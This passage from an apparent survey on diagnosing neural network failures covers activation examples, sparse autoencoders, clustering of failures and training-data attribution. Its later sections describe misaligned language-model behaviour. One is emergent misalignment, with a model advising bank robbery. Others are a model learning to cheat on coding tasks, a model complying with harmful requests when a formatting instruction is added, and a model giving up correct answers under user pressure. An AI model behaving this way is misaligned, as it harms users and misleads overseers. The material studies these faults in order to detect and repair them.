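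Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection covers only a small region of feature space, so its most extreme sentences in a given direction come from that region. Second, sentences that lie close together tend to have similar content, so the top ten will often share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. Third, people see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6. The illusion persisted without outliers, even though the most unusual 1 percent of the Quora questions had supplied 48 percent of all top examples.

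The same could happen with images. An engineer who has only wildlife photographs might name a unit "snow" when it responds to any bright, even surface, including a white wall. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew each set of examples from at least two parts of a mixed collection of texts. It argues that this makes the illusion less likely, but leaves the study of activations below the maximum to later work.

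If a unit's activation is 12 on its top photographs but only 3 on the misclassified husky, those photographs may not show what the unit responded to in the husky. It makes sense to look at examples from the whole range of activations, especially those close to 3.

Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each whole collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each common word occurred in each group. Within one collection, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections, but this is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once, so some neurons track something general.

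To test whether the network uses the feature, the engineer can set the suspected unit to zero for the misclassified husky and rerun the later layers. If the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky", the unit contributed to the failure, even if the engineer has mislabeled it. The engineer still needs examples to work out what in the photograph activated the unit.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so that each property corresponds to a direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-scale network that tries to recover these directions. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes its two parts. An encoder turns a vector $h$ from one layer of the original network into a longer list of activations $z_1, \dots, z_m$, none of them negative, and a decoder rebuilds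 $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$h \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k d_k$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also encourages most of the $z_k$ to be zero. One common way is to minimize

$$\lVert h - \textstyle\sum_k z_k d_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of each activation. The learned features then take the place of neurons, and the engineer looks at the top-activating examples of each.

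Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents snow as (1, 0), a collar as (0, 1) and a fence as (0.71, 0.71). A photograph of a fence activates both neurons, so fences appear among the top examples for both the "snow" neuron and the "collar" neuron. An autoencoder with all three directions could rebuild the fence vector from 0.71 of snow and 0.71 of collar, for a total of 1.42, or from 1.0 of fence alone. Training favors the smaller total, so the top examples for the "fence" direction will contain fences.

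But the same rule can go wrong when a photograph has both snow and a collar. Its vector is (1, 1), which the autoencoder can rebuild with the least total activation as 1.41 times the fence feature. Such coincidences are less likely in real layers, which have thousands of neurons, but a learned feature is still only a direction. The experiment with random directions is a warning that readable examples alone do not show that the network uses a feature.

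### Finding features that accompany failures

A network may have thousands of features, and most of them have nothing to do with a particular failure. Singla and colleagues built a tool called Barlow to find the relevant ones. It looks for features whose presence or absence goes with a higher error rate, in five steps:

1. Collect the images of one class. These are either all images with that label, to study what the network misses, or all images to which the network gave that answer, to study its false alarms.
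2. Run them through a robust ResNet-50 and record the activations in its last hidden layer.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the network under investigation was wrong.
4. Fit a decision tree with at most three levels of questions, such as whether feature 1634 is below 1.38.
5. Show the engineer the groups with many errors, together with the top-activating images, heatmaps and feature attacks for the features that define them.

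Barlow ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by error coverage. The error rate is the share of a group's images that the network got wrong, and the error coverage is the share of all errors that fall in the group. A group with one image and one error has an error rate of 100 percent but tiny coverage, so it ranks low.

One case concerned images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog. The network was wrong on 20.93 percent of them. Where feature 1634 was low, it was wrong on 31.84 percent, an increase of 10.91 percentage points, and this group contained 45.61 percent of the errors. The top-activating images and heatmaps suggested that the feature detected dog collars. For every 100 images classified as ridgebacks, these figures imply the following numbers:

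| Collar feature | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.0 | 9.5 | 31.8% |
| High | 70.0 | 11.4 | 16.3% |
| All | 100.0 | 20.9 | 20.9% |

The network was about twice as likely to be wrong when the collar feature was low as when it was high. Singla and colleagues treat the collar as a spurious signal and suggest adding ridgebacks without collars to the training set.

But the same numbers could come from a network that ignored collars. This would happen if ridgebacks in this group wore collars more often than the other animals, so that the feature was low for 26 percent of the real ridgebacks and 46 percent of the others. A network that relied heavily on collars should also mistake other dogs *with* collars for ridgebacks. The engineer can test whether the network relies on collars by editing them out of some photographs and adding them to others.

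Among images labeled as purses, the network missed 30.85 percent overall, but 41.79 percent of those with a low value for a feature that seemed to detect buckles. Many purses have buckles, so the feature is relevant rather than spurious. Singla and colleagues call it overemphasized, meaning that it matters for the class but its absence should not be enough to cause a mistake. They suggest masking buckles in some training images.

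Barlow's features come from the robust network, even when an ordinary network made the errors. These features describe properties of the images that the failing network may not represent. The researchers say that their analysis finds correlations, and they leave causal tests to future work.

They looked for groups whose error rate was more than 10 percentage points above that of the whole class and that contained more than 20 percent of the class's errors. With one split per tree, they found at least one such group for 59.6 percent of ImageNet's classes when they grouped images by label, and for 21.1 percent when they grouped them by the network's answer. Because each tree chooses the best split from 20 features and many thresholds, some splits will look good by chance. An engineer should check them on images that the tree has not used.

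Singla and colleagues also tried Barlow with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each spent an hour on two classes. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. The others had trouble with features that seemed to combine two things, such as sky and wires, or could not see how the pictures related to the activation values. They wanted more than five examples. One participant noticed that a feature linked to seat belts looked like a hair detector, and another noticed that the network seemed to recognise water jugs only in professional photographs or on clean backgrounds.

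Most participants would have collected more data to correct the errors. The study gives good reason to think that engineers can use Barlow to form specific suspicions, but no evidence that those suspicions were correct, because nobody retrained the network to test them. The first class each participant saw also came from a set whose features the online workers had found easy to describe.

### Comparing a prediction with typical ones

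Barlow needs many failures to find a pattern. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, start from a single prediction and ask how it differs from the usual predictions of the same class. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), works on any trained network:

1. For each training image, calculate how much each feature in a chosen layer contributed to the class score. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this by passing the score backwards through the network and dividing it among the units of each layer according to their contributions. The result is a list of numbers $\nu$, one relevance per feature.
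2. Group the relevance lists of each class into a few clusters. PCX does this with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each cluster by its average $\mu$ and by how its members vary around that average.
3. Treat each average as a prototype, and display it through the training image whose list is closest.
4. For a new image, calculate how likely its list is under the clusters of the predicted class. A very low value means that the prediction is unusual.
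5. Subtract the nearest prototype from the new list:

$$\Delta = \nu - \mu$$

A large positive number in $\Delta$ means that a feature contributed more than usual, and a large negative number means that it contributed less. For example, when a network correctly recognised one flamingo, water contributed more than it did in the nearest prototype, and red colour contributed less. These prototypes represent a whole way of reaching an answer, rather than an image patch as in ProtoPNet.

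A spurious signal can appear in two ways. In this invented example, a network misclassifies a husky as a wolf, and the table shows how much three features contributed to that answer.

| | Snow | Muzzle | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified husky | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Typical wolf, if few training wolves stand in snow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Typical wolf, if all training wolves stand in snow | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

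In the first case, the difference for snow is +0.6, which gives the engineer an obvious reason to suspect snow. In the second case, the difference is zero, and the failure looks like an ordinary wolf. The classifier in the original husky experiment was probably of this second kind. The engineer would then have to look at the prototype and notice that it shouldn't include snow.

Dreyer and colleagues found several faults by inspecting prototypes of ImageNet classes. The most characteristic feature of the "carton" prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. A group of unusual training images in the same class showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used cat features to support the answer "carton". Some prototypes also revealed wrong labels, including tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car".

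PCX can also explain a failure on unfamiliar data. A VGG-16 network classified a blurry picture from a collection of scenes as a Windsor tie, and the prediction looked normal for that class. Comparing the picture with the class prototype showed that a "blur" feature was important in both. Many training pictures of Windsor ties were low-resolution, so the network had apparently learned to associate blur with ties. Sharpening the picture or blurring others would test this.

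Recording each feature's contribution to the answer (its relevance) worked better than recording its activation. Dreyer and colleagues took groups of eight related animal classes, made one prototype for each class, and assigned new images to the most likely one. With ResNet-18, this method chose the right class 66.5 percent of the time using relevances and 41.6 percent using average activations. This makes sense because a feature can be highly active without affecting the answer.

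PCX can also distinguish unfamiliar pictures from ordinary ones. For networks trained on birds, it scored 98.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 92.0 for the best of three established methods. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one of the established methods did slightly better. PCX becomes unstable for classes with few training images, because it cannot estimate how the features vary together. It also treats each neuron as one concept in these experiments, so its explanation of what was unusual will be misleading if a neuron responds to several things.

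### Grouping failures before looking at them

An engineer cannot study 5,000 failures one by one, but many of them may have the same cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, which sorts failures into groups. For each layer of the network, HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation to record which neurons contributed to each wrong answer, and measures the Euclidean distance between these records for every pair of failed images. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the most similar groups. HUDD keeps the clusters from the layer where they are most compact.

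The engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they share, such as closed eyes in images from a system that tracks a driver's gaze. To help repair the network, HUDD picks images that resemble the clusters from a new, unlabelled collection. The engineer labels only these and retrains the network with them. According to *HUDD* (2022), the clusters also help the engineer choose a remedy. If they reveal a gap in the training set, more training may help, but if they contain borderline cases, the system may need another safeguard, such as radar to support the camera in a car that checks for unattended children.

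HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a car manufacturer may not have if it bought the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SAFE, which avoids this need by computing feature vectors for the failed images with a different network, VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet. SAFE then reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions and clusters them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions of any shape and treats isolated points as noise.

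The same group later compared 99 variants of the two methods in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023). They used six networks for tasks in cars, such as detecting drowsiness and predicting the steering angle. So that they would know what caused each failure, they took test images that the networks handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed. Some alterations, such as blur, noise and darkness, affected the whole image. Others added an object, such as a mask or a hand in front of the driver's face.

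The evaluation measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have the same alteration, and coverage, the share of alterations for which at least one cluster was 90 percent pure. The three best variants all combined DBSCAN with UMAP, a compression method that keeps similar images close together. An alteration counted as rare if it affected less than 18 percent of the failed images.

| Source of the feature vectors | Purity | Coverage | Purity for rare alterations | Coverage of rare alterations |
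|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% | 94% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 87% | 71% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100.0% | 91% | 82% |

The researchers recommend the VGG-16 version because it performed best on rare alterations. None of the variants did well when an alteration affected fewer than 5 percent of the failures, which is a serious gap in safety work, where a rare failure may be the dangerous one. The clusters were small enough to inspect. Three quarters contained at most 13 images, and in an earlier study by the same group, people needed only five images per cluster to identify the cause.

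Artificial alterations probably favour SAFE. Any good image network can detect blur, while HUDD records which neurons contributed and may put two blurred images in different clusters. On failures that three of the networks already had, such as eyes almost on the border between two gaze directions, the VGG-16 version had a purity of 87 percent and covered every known type. A version of HUDD with DBSCAN and UMAP had a higher purity, 92 percent, but covered only 91 percent of the types. Coverage was easier to achieve in this test, because a type counted as covered if it was the most common one in any cluster.

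SAFE clusters failed images using features from VGG-16, not from the failing network. The clusters are enough to describe the situations in which a system is unsafe, as safety standards require, but they reveal less about the fault. Attaoui and colleagues call whatever the images in a cluster have in common a "root cause", but, as with retrieved neighbours, that property may be just as common outside the cluster. Barlow automatically compares failures with correctly handled images, while HUDD and SAFE use only the failures.

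### Persona features in a language model

The most detailed diagnosis of this kind in a language model concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this failure with bad advice on other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

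Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know why narrow training had such a broad effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the data from the model's original training. They then compared the model before and after the extra training:

1. They gave both versions 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, and recorded the average activation of every feature.
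2. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They tested the candidates by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_k$$

4. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers in the original model without making more than 10 percent of its answers incoherent.
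5. They read the top-activating examples of these ten to find out what they represented.

The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

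These examples suggest that training on bad advice about cars strengthens the model's features for villains, one of many kinds of characters it learned to imitate during its original training. The training strengthens these features because they make bad advice more likely. Villains also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the model's answers to other questions change as well.

This case avoids some of the weaknesses of reading top examples alone. The researchers looked at both web pages and conversations with chatbots. In the conversations, the toxic persona feature responded to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) in which users told the model to play a character. This fits the interpretation from the web pages, whereas BERT's neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each collection. Steering also showed that the toxic persona feature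 affects the model's behaviour.

The toxic persona feature does not fully explain the failure. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Steering the original model with any single feature did not make it behave exactly like any of the retrained models. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features and the behaviour are connected.

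The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of a failure. It was already more active when only 5 percent of the extra training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, even though the model scored zero on the test for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 percent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 percent for code. In another experiment, the feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and that model also scored zero on the main test.

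The researchers had already seen the misbehaviour, had 44 questions that brought it out, and compared two versions of a model separated by a short period of training. To see how much knowing the misbehaviour had helped, they repeated the ranking with the extra training data instead of the questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An engineer reading the examples for those 100 features might have become suspicious, but would still have needed to guess which behaviour to test.

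Several papers from 2026 build on this work. BLOCK-EM tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking selected autoencoder features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether the persona features in the original explanation cause the misalignment or merely describe a model that is already misaligned. It identifies a small set of persona directions before any harmful training, then intervenes on them and compares the effects with those of matched random directions. This comparison is a useful control because random directions in BERT also looked meaningful.

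In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers examined the 200 features that had increased most and the 200 that had decreased most in several models. Most of the features this search returned had no apparent connection with misalignment and concerned things like prompt structure or particular words. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become stronger in every model, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had become weaker. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. After reading the feature descriptions, the researchers chose about 30 features per model to test by steering.

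## Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training examples

Persona features describe what changed inside a misaligned model, but an engineer who wants to repair the training data needs to know which examples caused the change. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found such examples for a fault in OLMo 2, a family of language models from AllenAI. The fault arose by accident during the ordinary training of a released model, and they followed it from the first symptom to a retraining test.

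OLMo 2 learned to answer users in two stages, first by imitating example answers and then by training on 378,341 preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one accepted and one rejected, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To produce the pairs, twenty language models wrote answers and GPT-4o graded them. The answer with the highest grade became the accepted one, and another, chosen at random from the rest, became the rejected one.

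After preference training, the version with 7 billion weights sometimes complied with harmful requests it had previously refused if they came with a harmless instruction about the form of the answer. Xiao and Aranguri collected 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts, and a language-model judge rated 7.63 percent of the answers harmful. The rate had been close to zero before preference training, and stayed low afterwards for requests without the extra instruction. Safety tests usually use harmful requests without such instructions, so they would miss this failure.

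### Two difference vectors

The method compares what changed in the model's answers with what each preference pair rewards. It takes all its measurements from the copy of the model saved before preference training. Let $\bar a(p, r)$ be the average feature vector at one layer over the words of answer $r$, when that copy reads prompt $p$ followed by $r$. If the model answered $r_0$ before preference training and $r_1$ afterwards, the behaviour change vector is

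$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$$

For a preference pair $d$ with accepted answer $r_d^+$ and rejected answer $r_d^-$, the datapoint vector is

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-)$$

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, one for compliance and one for length, and the behaviour change vector was (0.8, 0.2). A pair whose preferred response complies and whose rejected response refuses might have the vector (0.7, 0.3), which gives a score of 0.99. A pair whose preferred response differs only in being longer, with the vector (0, 0.6), scores 0.24. A pair whose preferred response refuses, with the vector (−0.7, −0.3), scores −0.99, because it pushes the model the other way.

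The calculation takes little compute because it needs no gradients. But it assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in feature space and that training on a pair moves the model along that pair's vector. A high score is therefore evidence that a pair resembles the behaviour, as a near neighbour does, but not that the pair influenced it.

### How clustering exposed the behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri started without this failure in mind. They took random samples of real user prompts and preference pairs, and computed the score for every combination of a prompt and a pair. They put the scores in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair, then used a clustering algorithm to reorder the rows and columns so that similar ones were next to each other.

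The published example started from 350 prompts and 350 pairs. One block of high scores came from answers with more bold type, and another from longer replies to greetings. A third block showed high scores between harmful prompts that the model had begun to answer and pairs in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. The same blocks appeared in other random samples, but a person still had to read them and decide which ones mattered. This search could easily miss a rarer fault. If only 100 of the 378,341 pairs were faulty, a sample of 350 would usually contain none of them.

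To rank the whole dataset, the researchers needed a vector that represented this failure more exactly. They had another language model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 that drew harmful answers only after preference training and only with the extra instruction. They averaged the 150 behaviour change vectors, taken at layer 20, to get their probing vector. Steering the earlier copy with this vector raised its compliance with harmful requests that included the extra instruction from zero to 29 percent. It hardly affected responses to requests without the instruction, so the vector captured this failure rather than harmfulness in general.

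The pairs that scored highest against the probing vector consistently had a harmful prompt, an accepted answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. This suggested that the automated grading had mislabelled them by rating compliance above refusal.

### The retraining test

Xiao and Aranguri tested this suspicion by repeating the preference training after either removing the top-ranked pairs or swapping their labels so that refusal became the accepted answer. For comparison, they did the same with random pairs and with the top pairs from two other rankings. One ranking used LESS, a gradient method related to TracIn. The other used a language-model judge to rate how toxic each answer was, and put pairs first if the accepted answer was much more toxic than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each retraining. With the original training data, it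 was 7.63 percent.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

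Removing the 30,000 pairs closest to the probing vector cut the rate to 2.86 percent, and swapping their labels cut it to 1.66 percent. This is good evidence that the pairs contributed to the failure, but the headline reductions of 63 and 78 percent seem to overstate their effect. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96 percent, nearly half the reduction from swapping the closest pairs. Compared with the random controls, choosing pairs by their scores cut the rate by 57 percent for removal and 67 percent for swapping.

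The model refused these requests before preference training, so anything that weakens the training probably moves it back towards refusal. A random swap usually teaches the model to prefer the worse answer, which would explain why random swaps made it safer. The mathematics scores fit this explanation. Accuracy on a set of school-level problems rose from 53.8 to 72.5 percent during preference training, but fell to 68.5 percent with 30,000 random swaps and 68.2 percent with 30,000 targeted ones. Removing pairs caused no such drop, which makes it the better repair here.

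The controls also show roughly how noisy the results are. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate to 8.18 percent, while removing 30,000 lowered it to 6.67 percent. The published error margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, so a difference of about one percentage point between two rankings means little.

A cruder repair produced the lowest harmful rate. Xiao and Aranguri looked for source models whose accepted answers appeared unusually often among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair with an answer from the four most over-represented models. When they chose the models with the probing vector, the harmful rate fell to 2.33 percent. When they instead scored each pair by its best match with any of the 150 separate vectors, they got a slightly different four models, and dropping the pairs with answers from those models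 lowered the rate to 1.17 percent.

That repair removed far more data. The four models had written 92,622 accepted answers, about a quarter of the total, and only 1,130 of these were in the top 3,000. The researchers did not run a control that dropped four models at random, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right models.

### Which ranking to use

With only 3,000 removals, the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probing vector. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure a local sensitivity that works well for the most relevant pairs but becomes noisy further down the list, while similarity in feature space stays reliable. The removal results fit this explanation, but the swapping results don't, because with 12,000 swaps the gradient ranking did better, reaching 2.57 percent compared with 6.33 percent for the probing vector.

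The judge probably did well early because the worst pairs are easy to recognise from their text. After finding those, it seems to have had little left to find, since its results hardly changed between 3,000 and 30,000 removals. The probing vector averages many answers, which also differ in tone and length, so its top 3,000 pairs may include fewer of the worst ones.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probing vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, excluding preparation. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the extra instruction and from both copies of the model, for a total of 3.2 million answers. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them. An engineer who can already describe the suspected fault in words may therefore do well to start with a judge and try removing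 a few thousand training examples.

The retraining evidence covers one behaviour in one model family. Each test needs a full run of preference training, and few developers publish both their training data and the intermediate copies of their models. Xiao and Aranguri also applied the clustering to the newer OLMo 3 and found harmful role-play, which rose from 39.3 to 70.0 percent on the selected prompts during preference training. They did not use a retraining test to trace that failure.

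### A fault spread across the whole dataset

The OLMo 2 diagnosis worked because a limited number of preference pairs caused much of the failure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method could not repair a different failure. Preference training had made OLMo 3 more likely to give up a correct answer when the user objected, raising the rate from 12 to 32 percent. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, chosen by their scores, did not lower the rate.

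None of the pairs looked wrong. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of them, and the model never abandoned a right answer under pressure in those 11. The accepted answers were no more likely to agree with the user than the rejected ones.

Blank and colleagues found the cause in how the developers had built the dataset. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every accepted answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected answer. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 apparently learned this difference from many weak signals. A model trained only on these pairs gave in 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed.

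Reversing the labels confirms the diagnosis but is a poor repair, because it teaches the model to prefer the small model's worse answers. Blank and colleagues suggest taking both answers in each pair from models that give in about equally often. An engineer could read hundreds of top-ranked pairs without suspecting this fault, so it makes sense to compare the data sources as well as individual examples.

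### Bad advice and web documents

The difficulty is different with emergent misalignment, because every example in the extra training data is visibly bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some examples do more harm than others. After they trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, about 45 percent of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's influence on those answers using an approximation to influence functions.

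Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing a random fifth changed it little. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, so training noise is less likely to explain the differences here than in the OLMo 2 experiments.

The ranking is therefore informative, but deleting the top-ranked examples is a poor way to fix the model. Training on only 5 percent of the data produced about the full rate of misalignment, so the four fifths left after the deletion contained more than enough bad advice. The rate still ranged from about 20 to 60 percent depending on which 5 percent was used. Part of the difference may reflect how well the model learned the bad advice, since models trained on the least influential fifth also gave less bad advice about careers.

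Influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them. An engineer who uses a list of harmful examples from another model should expect a weaker effect.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* looks for the text from which models may have learned the persona features. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment when used to steer a model, the researchers ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated the feature. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of coercion and control, and mocking opinion pieces.

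They then tested whether such documents could cause misalignment. When they trained models on the human-written documents, recast as answers to questions, at most 4.58 percent of a model's answers were misaligned, and 32 percent of that model's answers were incoherent. When they trained on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.42 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Training the same model on new questions and answers based on random documents produced 3.96 percent misaligned answers.

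The content of the documents therefore matters, but so does the form in which it is presented to the model. The documents came from an open collection used in place of the models' unpublished training data, so the result is evidence about the *kind* of text that produced the features but does not identify the specific documents. A direct test would require repeating the original training without such text, which the researchers could not afford.

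### Attributing changes in a model of refusal

A single influence score shows that an example mattered but not what it changed. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to say which internal features an example connects with refusal. They worked with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in four steps:

1. Run several thousand prompts through the model. For each prompt, record the activations of 75 sparse autoencoder features ($X$) and the log-probability of the words "I can't" ($Y$), which serves as a measure of refusal.
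2. Fit a linear formula that predicts refusal from the features. Its weights are

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small.

3. Take one training step on a single example and measure how $X$ and $Y$ change.
4. Calculate the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta W$, and multiply it by the old weights to get the example's score, $\Delta W \cdot W$.

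The score is positive if the example strengthens the model's existing tendencies and negative if it works against them. The separate changes in $X$ and $Y$ distinguish an example that alters how the model represents requests from one that makes it more likely to refuse the same requests.

Habibi and colleagues analysed 200 training examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Some had their largest effect on features they were not meant to change. Retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on the full set.

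The linear formula is the weak point. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it beat that baseline by a wider margin, with 63.9 percent compared with 50. One feature responded both to requests for conspiracy stories and to routine office emails, but the formula must give it a single weight. Habibi and colleagues accept that the formula is only a rough guide to what the model does. An example can therefore change refusal a great deal without changing the formula much.

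### Teaching a model to name its sources

An engineer who controls the training from the start can prepare for later diagnosis. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each training dataset a tag, which is a new word in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on every example in two forms. One is the ordinary prompt and answer. In the other, a debug marker comes before the prompt and the dataset's tag follows the answer. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses,

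$$L = L_{\text{standard}} + \beta L_{\text{debug}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the tags. When a developer later puts the marker before a prompt, the model adds a tag to its answer.

Mo and colleagues tested DebugLM on two 8-billion-weight models and five datasets. On new questions from these datasets, the models gave the right tag 95.9 and 95.7 percent of the time on average. A separate classifier with only 1 billion weights, which read the finished answers, reached 98.0 and 98.6 percent. DebugLM did better than the classifier on questions that needed facts from two sources (99.6 percent compared with 95.8 percent for one of the models). However, this test counted a success if both tags appeared anywhere in ten attempts.

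These results show that a model can learn to recognise which dataset a question and answer resemble. The experiments did not leave a dataset out to test whether the named dataset caused the answer. The five datasets covered very different material, such as invented authors, medical questions and common misconceptions. If training on bad advice about cars leads a model to recommend a crime, the tag might name a dataset about crime instead of the one about cars.

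Developers can also block a source by putting its tag after the debug marker. The model then refuses nearly all questions that belong to that dataset and answers almost all others. This can contain a problem quickly, but the fault stays in the weights. DebugLM also has to be part of the training, so it cannot diagnose a model that was trained without it.

### When a model learns from its own outputs

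The methods above assume a fixed set of training examples, but in online reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples during training. It produces several answers to a prompt, called rollouts. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Deleting one rollout can change all later ones, because a slightly different model then generates them.

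In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built a test bed called BehaviorTrace to find out whether attribution still works under these conditions. Nautiyal taught a model with 1.5 billion weights a harmless behaviour, which was to answer one nonsense word with another. After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200, some rollouts earned a bonus if they contained the second word. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the rollouts that earned the bonus made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common on the test prompts. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect, so the bonus rollouts were known to be the cause.

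Gradient-based attribution found true causes about as well as a ranking by the length of the gradient alone, which contains no information about the behaviour. Around 40 percent of the rollouts that attribution ranked highest were true causes, compared with about 9 percent by chance.

The explanation lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

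$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training promotes or discourages a rollout. If four rollouts all earn zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one of them earns a bonus of 8, its advantage is 1.73 and the others' are −0.58, so the bonus creates a gradient. The rankings mostly picked out the steps in which the model had learned anything at all. Among those early steps, every method was close to chance. This was almost inevitable because the software had stored one gradient per step and gave all rollouts in that step the same score.

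Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each rollout, using new rollouts because the logs lacked the original text. By this stage, 82 to 93 percent of answers contained the planted word, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking the answers by the probability the model gave them separated those with the word from those without it at least as well as the gradients did.

After he corrected for this, the results were unstable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the direction of the gradient scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in three training runs with identical settings. On a new batch of answers from the second model, it scored 0.526 instead of 0.624. An engineer with a single run could have concluded either that the method worked or that it did not. Nautiyal recommends repeating the analysis over several training runs and batches of answers, and checking that the method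 beats rankings by gradient length and by probability.

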